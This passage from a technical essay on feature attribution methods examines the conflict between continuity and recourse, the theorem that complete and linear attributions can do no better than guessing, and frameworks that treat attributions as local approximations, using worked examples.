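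Another option is to require the guarantee only for inputs that can occur. This brings back the problem of the model that ignores an exact copy of the feature it uses. Fixing the copy guarantees the output for every input that can occur, so the copy becomes relevant and must get a nonzero score. Logical relevance then no longer implies the dummy axiom.

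## Continuity and recourse: two requirements that can conflict

Scores built from sufficient reasons can take only finitely many values, so if they change at all as the input moves, they jump. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar may then get quite different explanations of the same refusal. Continuity rules this out. With the model and the baseline fixed, it requires the scores at $y$ to approach the scores at $x$ as $y$ approaches $x$. A stronger form, Lipschitz continuity, also limits how fast the scores can change. For some constant $K$ and all inputs $x$ and $y$,

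$$\|A(x,x',f)-A(y,x',f)\|\le K\,\|x-y\|.$$

The continuity that Taimeskhanov and Garreau require is different, because there the input stays fixed and the model changes.

### Which methods are continuous

The plain gradient of a ReLU network is not continuous, since it is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border to the next. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the gradient is 0 at $x=0.99$ and 1 at $x=1.01$, although the output rises by only 0.01. Srinivas and Fleuret's weak dependence makes such jumps unavoidable because it requires the scores to depend only on the linear piece containing the input.

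With a single feature, completeness makes the IG score equal to $f(x)-f(x')$, so it is continuous whenever the model is. With two features this is no longer true. Lundstrom and colleagues give the counterexample $|x_1-x_2|$, which a network can compute as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. With a baseline of zeros, the scores at two neighbouring inputs are:

| Input | Output | IG | Baseline Shapley value |
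|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0.99)$ | 0.01 | $1,\,-0.99$ | $0.01,\,0$ |
| $(1,\,1.01)$ | 0.01 | $-1,\,1.01$ | $0,\,0.01$ |

The straight lines to the two inputs lie entirely on opposite sides of the kink. The output is the same at both inputs, but the IG scores change sign. The baseline Shapley values hardly change. They are averages of differences between outputs, so they are continuous for every continuous model, and each score changes at most twice as fast as the model's output does at its steepest.

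IG does better on smooth models. Suppose that no partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ exceeds $M$ in size, that the gradient itself is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and that feature $i$ ranges over an interval of width $w_i$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the IG score of feature $i$ is then Lipschitz with a constant of at most

$$M+\frac{w_i L}{2}.$$

The first term comes from the factor $x_i-x_i'$ in front of the integral, and the second comes from the slopes. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline, the points on the lines to two inputs are $t$ times as far apart as the inputs are. The slopes there therefore differ by at most $tL$ times the distance between the inputs, which averages to $L/2$ times that distance over the whole path. For $x_1^2x_2$ on the unit square, the bound for the first feature is about 3.6, while the score $\tfrac23x_1^2x_2$ never changes faster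 than about 1.5.

But smoothness alone doesn't guarantee much. If we round off the kink with $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+10^{-6}}$, IG becomes Lipschitz, but the first feature's score still falls from about 0.9 to $-0.9$ between the two inputs in the table, which is as bad as a jump for anyone reading the explanation. $L$ is now 2,000, so the bound is about 1,000.

### Reading scores as advice

One reason to want continuity is that similar people should get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) show in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that continuity can conflict with giving advice that provides recourse. They use "recourse" to mean a change to a person's own features that the person can make and that improves the model's output enough.

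To make this precise, let $\delta$ be the greatest distance the person can move, and let $u(f(x),f(y))$ measure how much they gain by moving from $x$ to $y$. For a loan applicant who has to reach a threshold, $u$ can simply be the new score $f(y)$. For someone who wants a better credit rating, it can be the increase $f(y)-f(x)$. The targets that are good enough form the set

$$T(x)=\{\,y:\ \|y-x\|\le\delta,\ \ u(f(x),f(y))\ge\tau\,\},$$

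possibly with further limits, such as that nobody can change their age. A method is recourse sensitive if, wherever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$A(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\qquad\text{for some }y\in T(x)\text{ and some }\alpha>0.$$

In other words, the list of scores must point from the person's input towards some input with a satisfactory output. This definition is lenient because it accepts any such direction, doesn't restrict the overall size of the scores, and allows any scores for people with no recourse. Counterfactual explanations, which name the nearest input with a satisfactory output, always satisfy it if we use the difference between that input and the person's own as the scores.

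Under the definition, a positive score means that the feature should be increased, which is not what a contribution means. Take $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, and suppose someone at $x=2$ wants to halve the output and can move by 1. They have to move right. The IG score is $f(2)-f(0)\approx-0.98$, which correctly reflects that the output is lower than at the baseline. Used as advice, however, the negative score would send them left, where the output is higher. This example, adapted from Fokkema and colleagues, is a stronger objection to using IG for advice than to IG itself.

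### The impossibility theorem

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for every budget $\delta>0$, every threshold $\tau$ and every measure of gain $u$, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The only condition on $u$ is that leaving the output unchanged is not good enough but some change is. The theorem also holds when people can change only a few features or move only in certain directions.

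The model can be as simple as $f(x)=x^2$. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2.

1. Moving left by 2 changes the output by $(x-2)^2-x^2=4-4x$, which is at least 1 if $x\le3/4$. For larger $x$, no move to the left is good enough.
2. By symmetry, moving right works exactly when $x\ge-3/4$.
3. The score must therefore be negative at $x=-1$, where only moving left works, and positive at $x=1$, where only moving right works.
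4. A continuous score that changes from negative to positive passes through zero. It cannot do so below $-3/4$ or above $3/4$, where its sign is fixed, so it must be zero somewhere in between.
5. Everyone between $-3/4$ and $3/4$ has recourse in both directions. A score of zero points in neither, so it violates recourse sensitivity.

For other measures of gain, the proof uses a function that is flat in the middle and changes to a better value on both sides.

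SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives $x^2$ a score of $2x$. This score is continuous but provides no recourse at $x=0$, where it is zero. Attribution methods also fail to provide recourse for an automated photo check that Fokkema and colleagues built. The check squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the photo if the result is large enough. For one rejected photo, the gradient methods (IG among them) gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave all pixels the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all the same large positive score. Darkening the background would have helped, but none of these maps showed that, and brightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

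Suppose there is only one feature and leaving it unchanged is never good enough. Then continuous and recourse sensitive scores exist if and only if we can put everyone who has recourse into a "left" or "right" group, matching a direction that works for them, so that neither group contains a member of the other or has one on its boundary. For $x^2$, everyone has recourse and the two groups must meet somewhere, so no such grouping exists.

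### More than one feature

Adding a feature that the model ignores does not solve the problem. If $f=x_1^2$, the vector of scores could in principle rotate from left to right through the $x_2$ direction, but moving in that direction leaves the output unchanged and so provides no recourse.

The conflict remains even if the model uses both features. Suppose that a bank approves anyone whose income $x_1$ or savings $x_2$ reach 1, so the model is $\max(x_1,x_2)$, and that applicants can move a distance of at most 0.5. At $(0.6,0.2)$ only a higher income leads to approval, and at $(0.2,0.6)$ only higher savings do. Everyone along the route from the first applicant to the second through $(0.6,0.6)$ has recourse, but only in directions within 37 degrees of one of the two axes. This leaves a gap of at least 16 degrees between the axes in which a step of 0.5 reaches neither threshold. Continuous attributions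 would have to turn through that gap, turn the long way round through directions that lower a feature, or shrink to zero, and none of these gives useful advice.

Fokkema and colleagues work out a case with more freedom. The model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1, and people can move by a distance $\delta$ that is at least 1 but less than 2. Suppose continuous scores, drawn as arrows, gave everyone inside a way out. On a circle just inside the boundary, no arrow can point straight at the centre, because the far side is out of reach. The arrows therefore make one full turn as we walk once around this circle, just as arrows pointing outwards would. On a tiny circle around the centre, the arrows all point almost the same way, so they make no full turn. The arrows change gradually as we shrink the large circle to the small one, but the number of full turns cannot go gradually from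 1 to 0. So an arrow must vanish somewhere, and the person there gets no advice.

The conflict disappears if $\delta$ is at least 2, because everyone inside can get out by moving in the same direction, such as to the right. It also disappears if $\delta$ is less than 1, because people near the centre have no way out, so the scores there may be zero.

### Ways out

One option is to restrict the models. If the accepted inputs form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members), every rejected person has exactly one nearest accepted input, which changes continuously with the person's features. Fokkema and colleagues show that an attribution pointing to that input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. This covers linear models and a bank that requires both income and savings to reach 1, but not the bank that accepts either. They find the restriction unworkable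 in general, because adding one squared feature to a linear model brings the conflict back.

Convexity also gives the Lipschitz form of continuity. *ElliCE* (2026) finds the nearest input that every model in a set of nearly equally good models would accept. In its theorem, an input meets this requirement if a linear score minus a penalty for uncertainty about the weights is high enough, which makes the accepted set convex. When an applicant's data change, the suggested target therefore moves no further than the data did.

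Stability across models is a separate requirement with its own impossibility result. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, so no single ranking can be faithful to all the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) resolves this by averaging over an ensemble of models. Averaging wouldn't help with $x^2$, because there is only one model and the problem comes from changing the input.

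Another way to resolve the conflict is to change the features. The circle model is linear in $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so an explanation could be "increase your distance from the centre in any way you like". For the photo check, it could be "increase the contrast". Such advice is good and continuous, but somebody has to find an abstract feature that the user understands and can act on.

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. For $x^2$, a person at 0 would learn that both directions work. But the set can still change abruptly. At $x=0.74$, moving left works but takes almost the whole budget, and at 0.76 it no longer works. Listing the distance required in each direction avoids this problem, because the distances, $\sqrt{x^2+1}+x$ to the left and $\sqrt{x^2+1}-x$ to the right, change continuously. However, the result is no longer a single score per feature,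 so it is not an attribution in the usual sense.

If neither the model nor the form of the explanation can change, one requirement must be dropped. Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse, since advice that doesn't work is useless however smoothly it varies. Counterfactual explanations then jump only where several accepted inputs tie for nearest or where the set of accepted inputs changes abruptly. When the goal is to reach a fixed threshold, the points with several nearest targets have zero total volume, but Fokkema and colleagues warn against ignoring them, because each jump is surrounded by a neighbourhood of people who can find someone similar with different advice.

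### Should an explanation jump?

Continuity is the wrong requirement for models whose output jumps. Suppose that a decision tree returns 0 for incomes below 50,000 dollars and 1 for the rest, with a baseline below the threshold. Completeness gives income a score of 0 at 49,999 and 1 at 50,000. A continuous score would have to differ from the output on at least one side of the threshold. A more reasonable requirement is that scores not change much faster than the output does. The baseline Shapley value meets this requirement, but IG fails it on $|x_1-x_2|$, where its scores switch sign without a corresponding jump in the output. A rounding error in the data could therefore reverse the explanation, which makes it harder to trust. Sarpong and Commey also list manipulation among the known failures, since an adversary can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

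Continuity is less suitable for advice, because the best action can jump even when the model is smooth. In a corridor with a fire exit at each end, the signs must switch from pointing left to pointing right somewhere. The only continuous alternative is a stretch with no arrow, which would leave people there without directions.

The fairness argument for continuity is also weaker than it looks, because two similar applicants always need similar amounts of effort, even if one should raise their income and the other their savings. However complicated the model is, the distance to the nearest accepted input never changes by more than the applicant's position does. At the bank that accepts enough of either feature, applicants at $(0.62,0.61)$ and $(0.61,0.62)$ get different advice, but each would also succeed by adding 0.4 to the feature recommended to the other.

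The applicants can't know this unless someone tells them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes that the provider of an explanation also state which inputs it holds for. For a counterfactual, this would include a box around the applicant in which everyone is refused and the same change would get everyone approved. A second box, around the suggested target, would show how much other features can change along the way without losing the approval.

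One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. An applicant with no savings receives a card stating that savings of 100 marks would get the loan. This holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job, among other things, could alter the decision. The card also states that the same advice applies to people under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. A decision tree is discontinuous wherever its decision changes, yet an applicant with this card knows which changes are safe. For a more erratic model, the range of safe changes might be so small that the advice would fail before anyone could follow it, and the card would show that too.

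## Usefulness for a stated question: the result that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing

Explanation cards help answer one question: which changes to an applicant's data will get the loan approved. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, apply a similar standard to attributions in general. They choose a question about the model and ask how reliably someone could answer it from the scores alone. Their main theorem is that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity, and the class of possible models is rich enough, the guaranteed accuracy of those answers is no better than random guessing.

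### The question as a hypothesis test

The questions concern the model's behavior near the input, when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. The recourse question is whether raising the feature gives a higher output on average than lowering it. The spurious-feature question is whether changing the feature changes the output at all. For example, a doctor might want to know whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect the output.

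Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the models for which one answer is right, say that the output rises with the feature, and let $\mathcal F_1$ be the models for which it falls. A decision rule $h$ takes the scores $A(f)$ and returns the probability of answering "falls". Its two success rates are

$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(A(f))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(A(f)).$$

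These are the true-negative and true-positive rates (specificity and sensitivity) for the least favourable model in each class. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability $\tau$ achieves $1-\tau$ and $\tau$, which sum to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

$$\mathrm{Spec}+\mathrm{Sens}\le1.$$

### Functions that share a score

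Take one feature, a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and a radius of 0.5. With one feature, completeness makes the score $f(2)-f(0)$.

| Function | Behavior between 1.5 and 2.5 | $f(0)$ | $f(2)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tfrac13x+\tfrac23\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5)$ | Rises with slope 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5)$ | Falls with slope $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
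| $1+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | Flat | 5 | 1 | $-4$ |

The second function rises slowly to 0.5 at $x=1.5$ and then faster. The third rises to 1.5 at the same point and then falls. Both equal 1 at the input, so both score 1. The first and last functions are identical near the input but score 1 and $-4$.

Suppose a rule answers "falls" with probability $h$ when the score is 1. It is right with probability $1-h$ on the second function and $h$ on the third, and these add up to 1. The general proof follows the same steps:

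1. Choose any two behaviors near the input that the user wants to tell apart.
2. Extend each one beyond the neighbourhood with straight pieces, and let the model ignore every other feature.
3. For such a model, the axioms require the feature's score to be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output if there are many baselines.
4. Adjust the slopes of the straight pieces until this difference is the same for both models.
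5. Any rule now receives identical scores for the two models, so its success rates on them sum to 1.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around the input, with at least some of the baseline's weight outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models contains the extended functions. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute any piecewise linear function, so knowing that the model is such a network doesn't avoid the result. Comparing IG with the Shapley value doesn't help either, because every complete and linear method gives the same score at step 4.

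Linearity plays a smaller part than the theorem's wording suggests. Completeness and dummy already fix the score of a function that depends on one feature, so the argument also covers Guided Integrated Gradients, which is not linear. Occlusion and the Banzhaf value give up completeness, but they too assign $f(x)-f(x')$ to a function of one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues blame both completeness and the use of a distant baseline. These examples suggest that the baseline does most of the damage. (The proof leaves out the conditional Shapley value, for which they expect a similar result.)

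They also note that limiting the models' steepness doesn't avoid the theorem, and the rising and falling functions in the table have no slope larger than 1 in size. But whether such a limit helps depends on how far away the baseline is. If the baseline moves from 0 to 1.4 and slopes are still limited to 1, a function that rises with slope 1 throughout the neighbourhood must score at least 0.4, and one that falls with slope $-1$ must score at most $-0.4$, so the sign of the score would answer the question.

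### Is the gradient any better?

Bilodeau and colleagues state that the plain gradient, unlike these methods, can perfectly separate models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not, if the radius is small enough. But in their proof the radius depends on the model, while the test requires one radius for the whole class. Compare $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with the same function plus $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.25)$. Both have a slope of 0 at $x=2$, but within the radius of 0.5 the second function rises by 0.25 while the first stays constant. The gradient therefore does no better than guessing here by the worst-case standard.

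The gradient needs a weaker assumption to do better than guessing than IG does with a distant baseline. For the gradient, a limit on how fast the slope can change near the input is enough. IG also requires an assumption about the model all the way back to the baseline.

Another of their results concerns average performance over a simple class of models, $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is $x=1$. With $n=2$ and equally likely baselines of $-0.8$ and $0.8$, the slope at the input is $2a-1$ and the attribution score is $0.36a-1$. When $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, the function rises at the input but the score is negative, so using the score's sign to infer the direction of the slope gives the wrong answer about 31% of the time.

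The paper claims an error rate of at least a quarter for every baseline distribution in which the average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, but the calculation also requires the average of $x$ to be zero. With a single baseline of 0.8, the score is $0.36a-0.2$ and its sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. In either case, someone who knew that the model belonged to this class could use the score to solve for $a$ and get the slope exactly, so the errors come from using only the score's sign.

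### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, which training might rarely produce. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five were tabular, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The other three were the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

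For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up or down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. For images, they sampled ten pixels per example. The recourse rule predicted that raising a feature would help if its score exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature rule used the size of the score to predict whether moving the feature would change the output more than it changed in 80% of reference cases. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, so random guessing lies on the diagonal.

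The curves for SHAP and IG were close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, which Bilodeau and colleagues tentatively attribute to the greater complexity of the models.

The recourse rule puts SHAP and IG at a disadvantage unrelated to the theorem. For a linear model $wx$ with a baseline of zero, the IG score is $wx$, which has the opposite sign to $w$ when $x$ is negative. In the tabular data, zero was each feature's mean, so the rule would give the wrong direction for about half of all inputs even if the network were linear. SHAP scores have the same problem because they compare each feature with its average. Dividing each score by $x-x'$ would fix it for linear models. The sign problem may partly explain why IG usually did better with each feature's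 minimum as the baseline, since $x-x'$ is then never negative. It doesn't explain the results on images, where zero was already the minimum and plain gradients also did badly.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs a feature that varies over an interval, and a criterion is either kept or removed. The inference is still unsafe, because in the earlier example of $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, both features score zero even though removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

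### Asking the model directly

If the question is whether the output changes when certain features change a little, one can change them and look. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for models that are $L$-Lipschitz, where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature. Their procedure draws $n$ random inputs from the neighbourhood and declares the model sensitive if any output differs from the original. It never raises a false alarm. For $p$ features and a change of at least $\varepsilon$, they give its true-positive rate as

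$$1-\left(1-\Bigl(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

By the paper's estimate, a rate of 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations with ten watermark pixels, $L=1$, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output.

That estimate is too low for the worst case because the formula assumes that the region where the output has changed lies entirely inside the neighbourhood. If the largest change occurs at a corner of the neighbourhood, only half of the region's width fits inside for each feature. This removes the 2 from the formula, and random sampling then takes about 22 million evaluations. A regular grid with three values per pixel needs only $3^{10}=59{,}049$. No point is more than 0.0084 from this grid, so it detects every change of 0.01 with certainty. The paper's lower bound for any strategy in this example is about 900 evaluations.

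The grid needs many evaluations to test joint changes to several features. For a single feature, it needs three, fewer than the 20 to 300 that IG usually takes. But the guarantee depends on a limit on the model's steepness, and few people who use a large network know such a limit.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem is about what one can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods, but later papers have misreported it as a conflict between axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that, because of the theorem, choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. *The Attribution Impossibility* credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Bilodeau and colleagues show in an appendix that IG and the baseline Shapley value satisfy both.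 Taimeskhanov and Garreau summarize the theorem more accurately. They say, roughly, that if the assumptions about the model are too general, a large positive score doesn't justify concluding that the feature is important.

The theorem also allows complete and linear methods to work well on particular networks. If a model is linear, a feature's score determines the model's slope for that feature whenever the feature's value differs from its baseline. A network trained on a small table of data may be close to linear near most inputs. The theorem rules out a guarantee for someone who knows only the scores and the broad class the model belongs to, and a developer often knows more.

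Whether the method works also depends on the question. For all four functions in the table, the score correctly gives the difference between the outputs at 2 and at 0, so a user who asks about that difference gets the right answer. The method fails when the question is about the neighbourhood of the input but the comparison is with a point outside it.

### How much one has to know about the model

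Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define informativeness without reference to a particular question. They start with the set of models that the user considers possible, given the model's output at the input being explained. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one. They measure complexity by how well the best-fitting function in the set can match random labels, which is called Rademacher complexity.

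If the user knows that the model is linear, the output and gradient at one input determine the model exactly, so the gradient is informative. This changes if the model can also have tiny wiggles. For example, the function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $x$, but its slope at zero is 11. When such functions are possible, the gradient gives no information about the model elsewhere, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is no longer informative. They reach the same conclusion for gradients on the class of all differentiable functions and for SHAP on the class of all decision trees. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small enough, and SHAP does if the trees are shallow.

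This agrees with the counterexample to the gradient's supposed advantage, so switching from IG to gradients isn't enough when nothing limits the model's complexity. Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer either disclose such a limit or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region.

This standard is stricter than many users need. It counts the gradient of a wiggly function as uninformative because the gradient doesn't help to predict the function at other points. But the gradient is the function's exact slope at the input, and someone who wants only that slope has learned it. Bilodeau and colleagues' framework handles this case better because it starts from what the user wants to know.

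The question also has to specify which model it is about. In an example from *The Attribution Impossibility*, a lender retrains the same kind of model 20 times with different random seeds, and income and debt-to-income ratio may each rank as the most important feature in about half of the runs. If the lender wants to know which feature matters more to models trained this way, the paper recommends training at least five and testing whether the difference in average importance exceeds the noise. The answer may be that the two features tie.

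### Attributions as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, take prediction of the model's behavior as the common purpose of all attributions. Given a model $f$ and an input $x$, their framework picks the simple function $g$ that best approximates $f$ in a chosen neighbourhood:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

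Here $\mathcal G$ is a class of simple functions, usually linear ones, $\mathcal Z$ is a distribution of perturbations $\xi$ of the input, and $\ell$ measures the error. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the scores. Han and colleagues show that eight methods are instances of this scheme: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, IG, LIME, C-LIME (a LIME variant that uses Gaussian noise), occlusion, and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression). Some fit the model's outputs and others fit its gradients.

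For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, four of the methods give these scores:

| Method | What the linear function has to match | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slopes at the input | 2, 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | Slopes in a cloud around the input | 2, 1.25 |
| IG | Slopes on the line from baseline to input | 2/3, 1/3 |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs at the four corners | 1/2, 1/2 |

So $2/3$ and $1/2$, which the usual axioms gave no grounds for choosing between, are the best fits to the same function in different places. On this view, neither is a better division of the output. The corners are the right place to fit for predicting the effect of removing whole features, and the line is right for finding the average slope on the way up from zero.

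Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the smallest maximum error that any simple function in $\mathcal G$ can achieve over the whole input space. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its maximum error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. They prove this by finding a point where the explanation's error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$ and building a neighbourhood around it. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the simple functions are straight lines, then $d(f,\mathcal G)=1/2$. The tangent at $x=1$ is very accurate near that point but is off by 4 at $x=-1$.

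This is a modest result, since nobody expects a straight line to fit a curve everywhere. It is no evidence against the explanation within the neighbourhood it was made for. Bilodeau and colleagues emphasise that their own theorem, by contrast, concerns exactly the region the user asked about.

### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues also propose a selection rule called model recovery. If the model already belongs to the class of simple functions, the method must be able to return the model itself. For a linear model with weights $w$, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return $w$. The other five methods return $w_ix_i$ for each feature, so they fail. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data. For binary data, where slopes have no meaning, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. None of the eight methods passes for features with several discrete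 values, so they advise designing a new one.

IG would pass if it dropped the factor $x_i-x_i'$ and reported only the average slope, but it would then lose completeness. The rule therefore favours slopes over contributions. One could also say that IG recovers a linear model as a function of how far each feature has moved from baseline to input, with coefficients $w_ix_i$. Han and colleagues trace the failure to the way the error is written, so the rule works best for people who have already decided they want slopes.

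Their experiments used data on life expectancy by country, with 20 features, and on home-equity credit lines, with 24. They tested explanations for 100 inputs by perturbing the features that each method ranked highest or lowest. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The choice of perturbation can therefore determine which method does best on a benchmark. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small continuous changes, so it isn't surprising that gradients outperformed SHAP and IG in some of their tables.

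### Can a task be an axiom?

A criterion tied to a task can be an axiom if it applies to every model and input in a stated class. One example is that the sign of the score always gives the direction in which the output rises. Another is recourse sensitivity, which conflicts with continuity. A good result on ten trained networks is evidence about a method, but it isn't an axiom.

An axiom of this kind has to specify the question, the class of models and the rule for reading the scores. Once these are fixed, there is little left to characterize, because the obvious method is to compute the answer. For the recourse question, each feature can be scored by the model's average output when the feature is up to $\delta$ higher, minus the average when it is up to $\delta$ lower. In the first three rows of the table of functions with shared scores, this gives 0, 0.5 and $-0.5$, all with the correct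 sign. The score also satisfies linearity and dummy, so linearity does not prevent a method from answering this question, although Li and colleagues used a version of the guessing theorem to argue against linear methods.

The main objection to requiring a stated question is that people often want an explanation before they know what to ask. A bank may give the same scores to an applicant, an auditor and an engineer, and a score made for one of them could mislead the others. The bank could provide several scores and label each with its question, which would work for three questions but hardly for thirty. A general-purpose attribution could replace these scores only if readers could draw correct conclusions from it, and Bilodeau and colleagues have undermined that assumption.

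Some questions also have no answer that one can check by running the model. If an applicant's estimated risk is 0.3 above the baseline, no further evaluation will show how much of the 0.3 to attribute to income and how much to debt. Axioms such as symmetry and proportionality were meant for that problem, and a test of predictions can't replace them there. But if the applicant only wants to know whether paying off 1,000 euros of debt would change the decision, the bank can lower the debt by that amount and run the model again, without dividing the 0.3.
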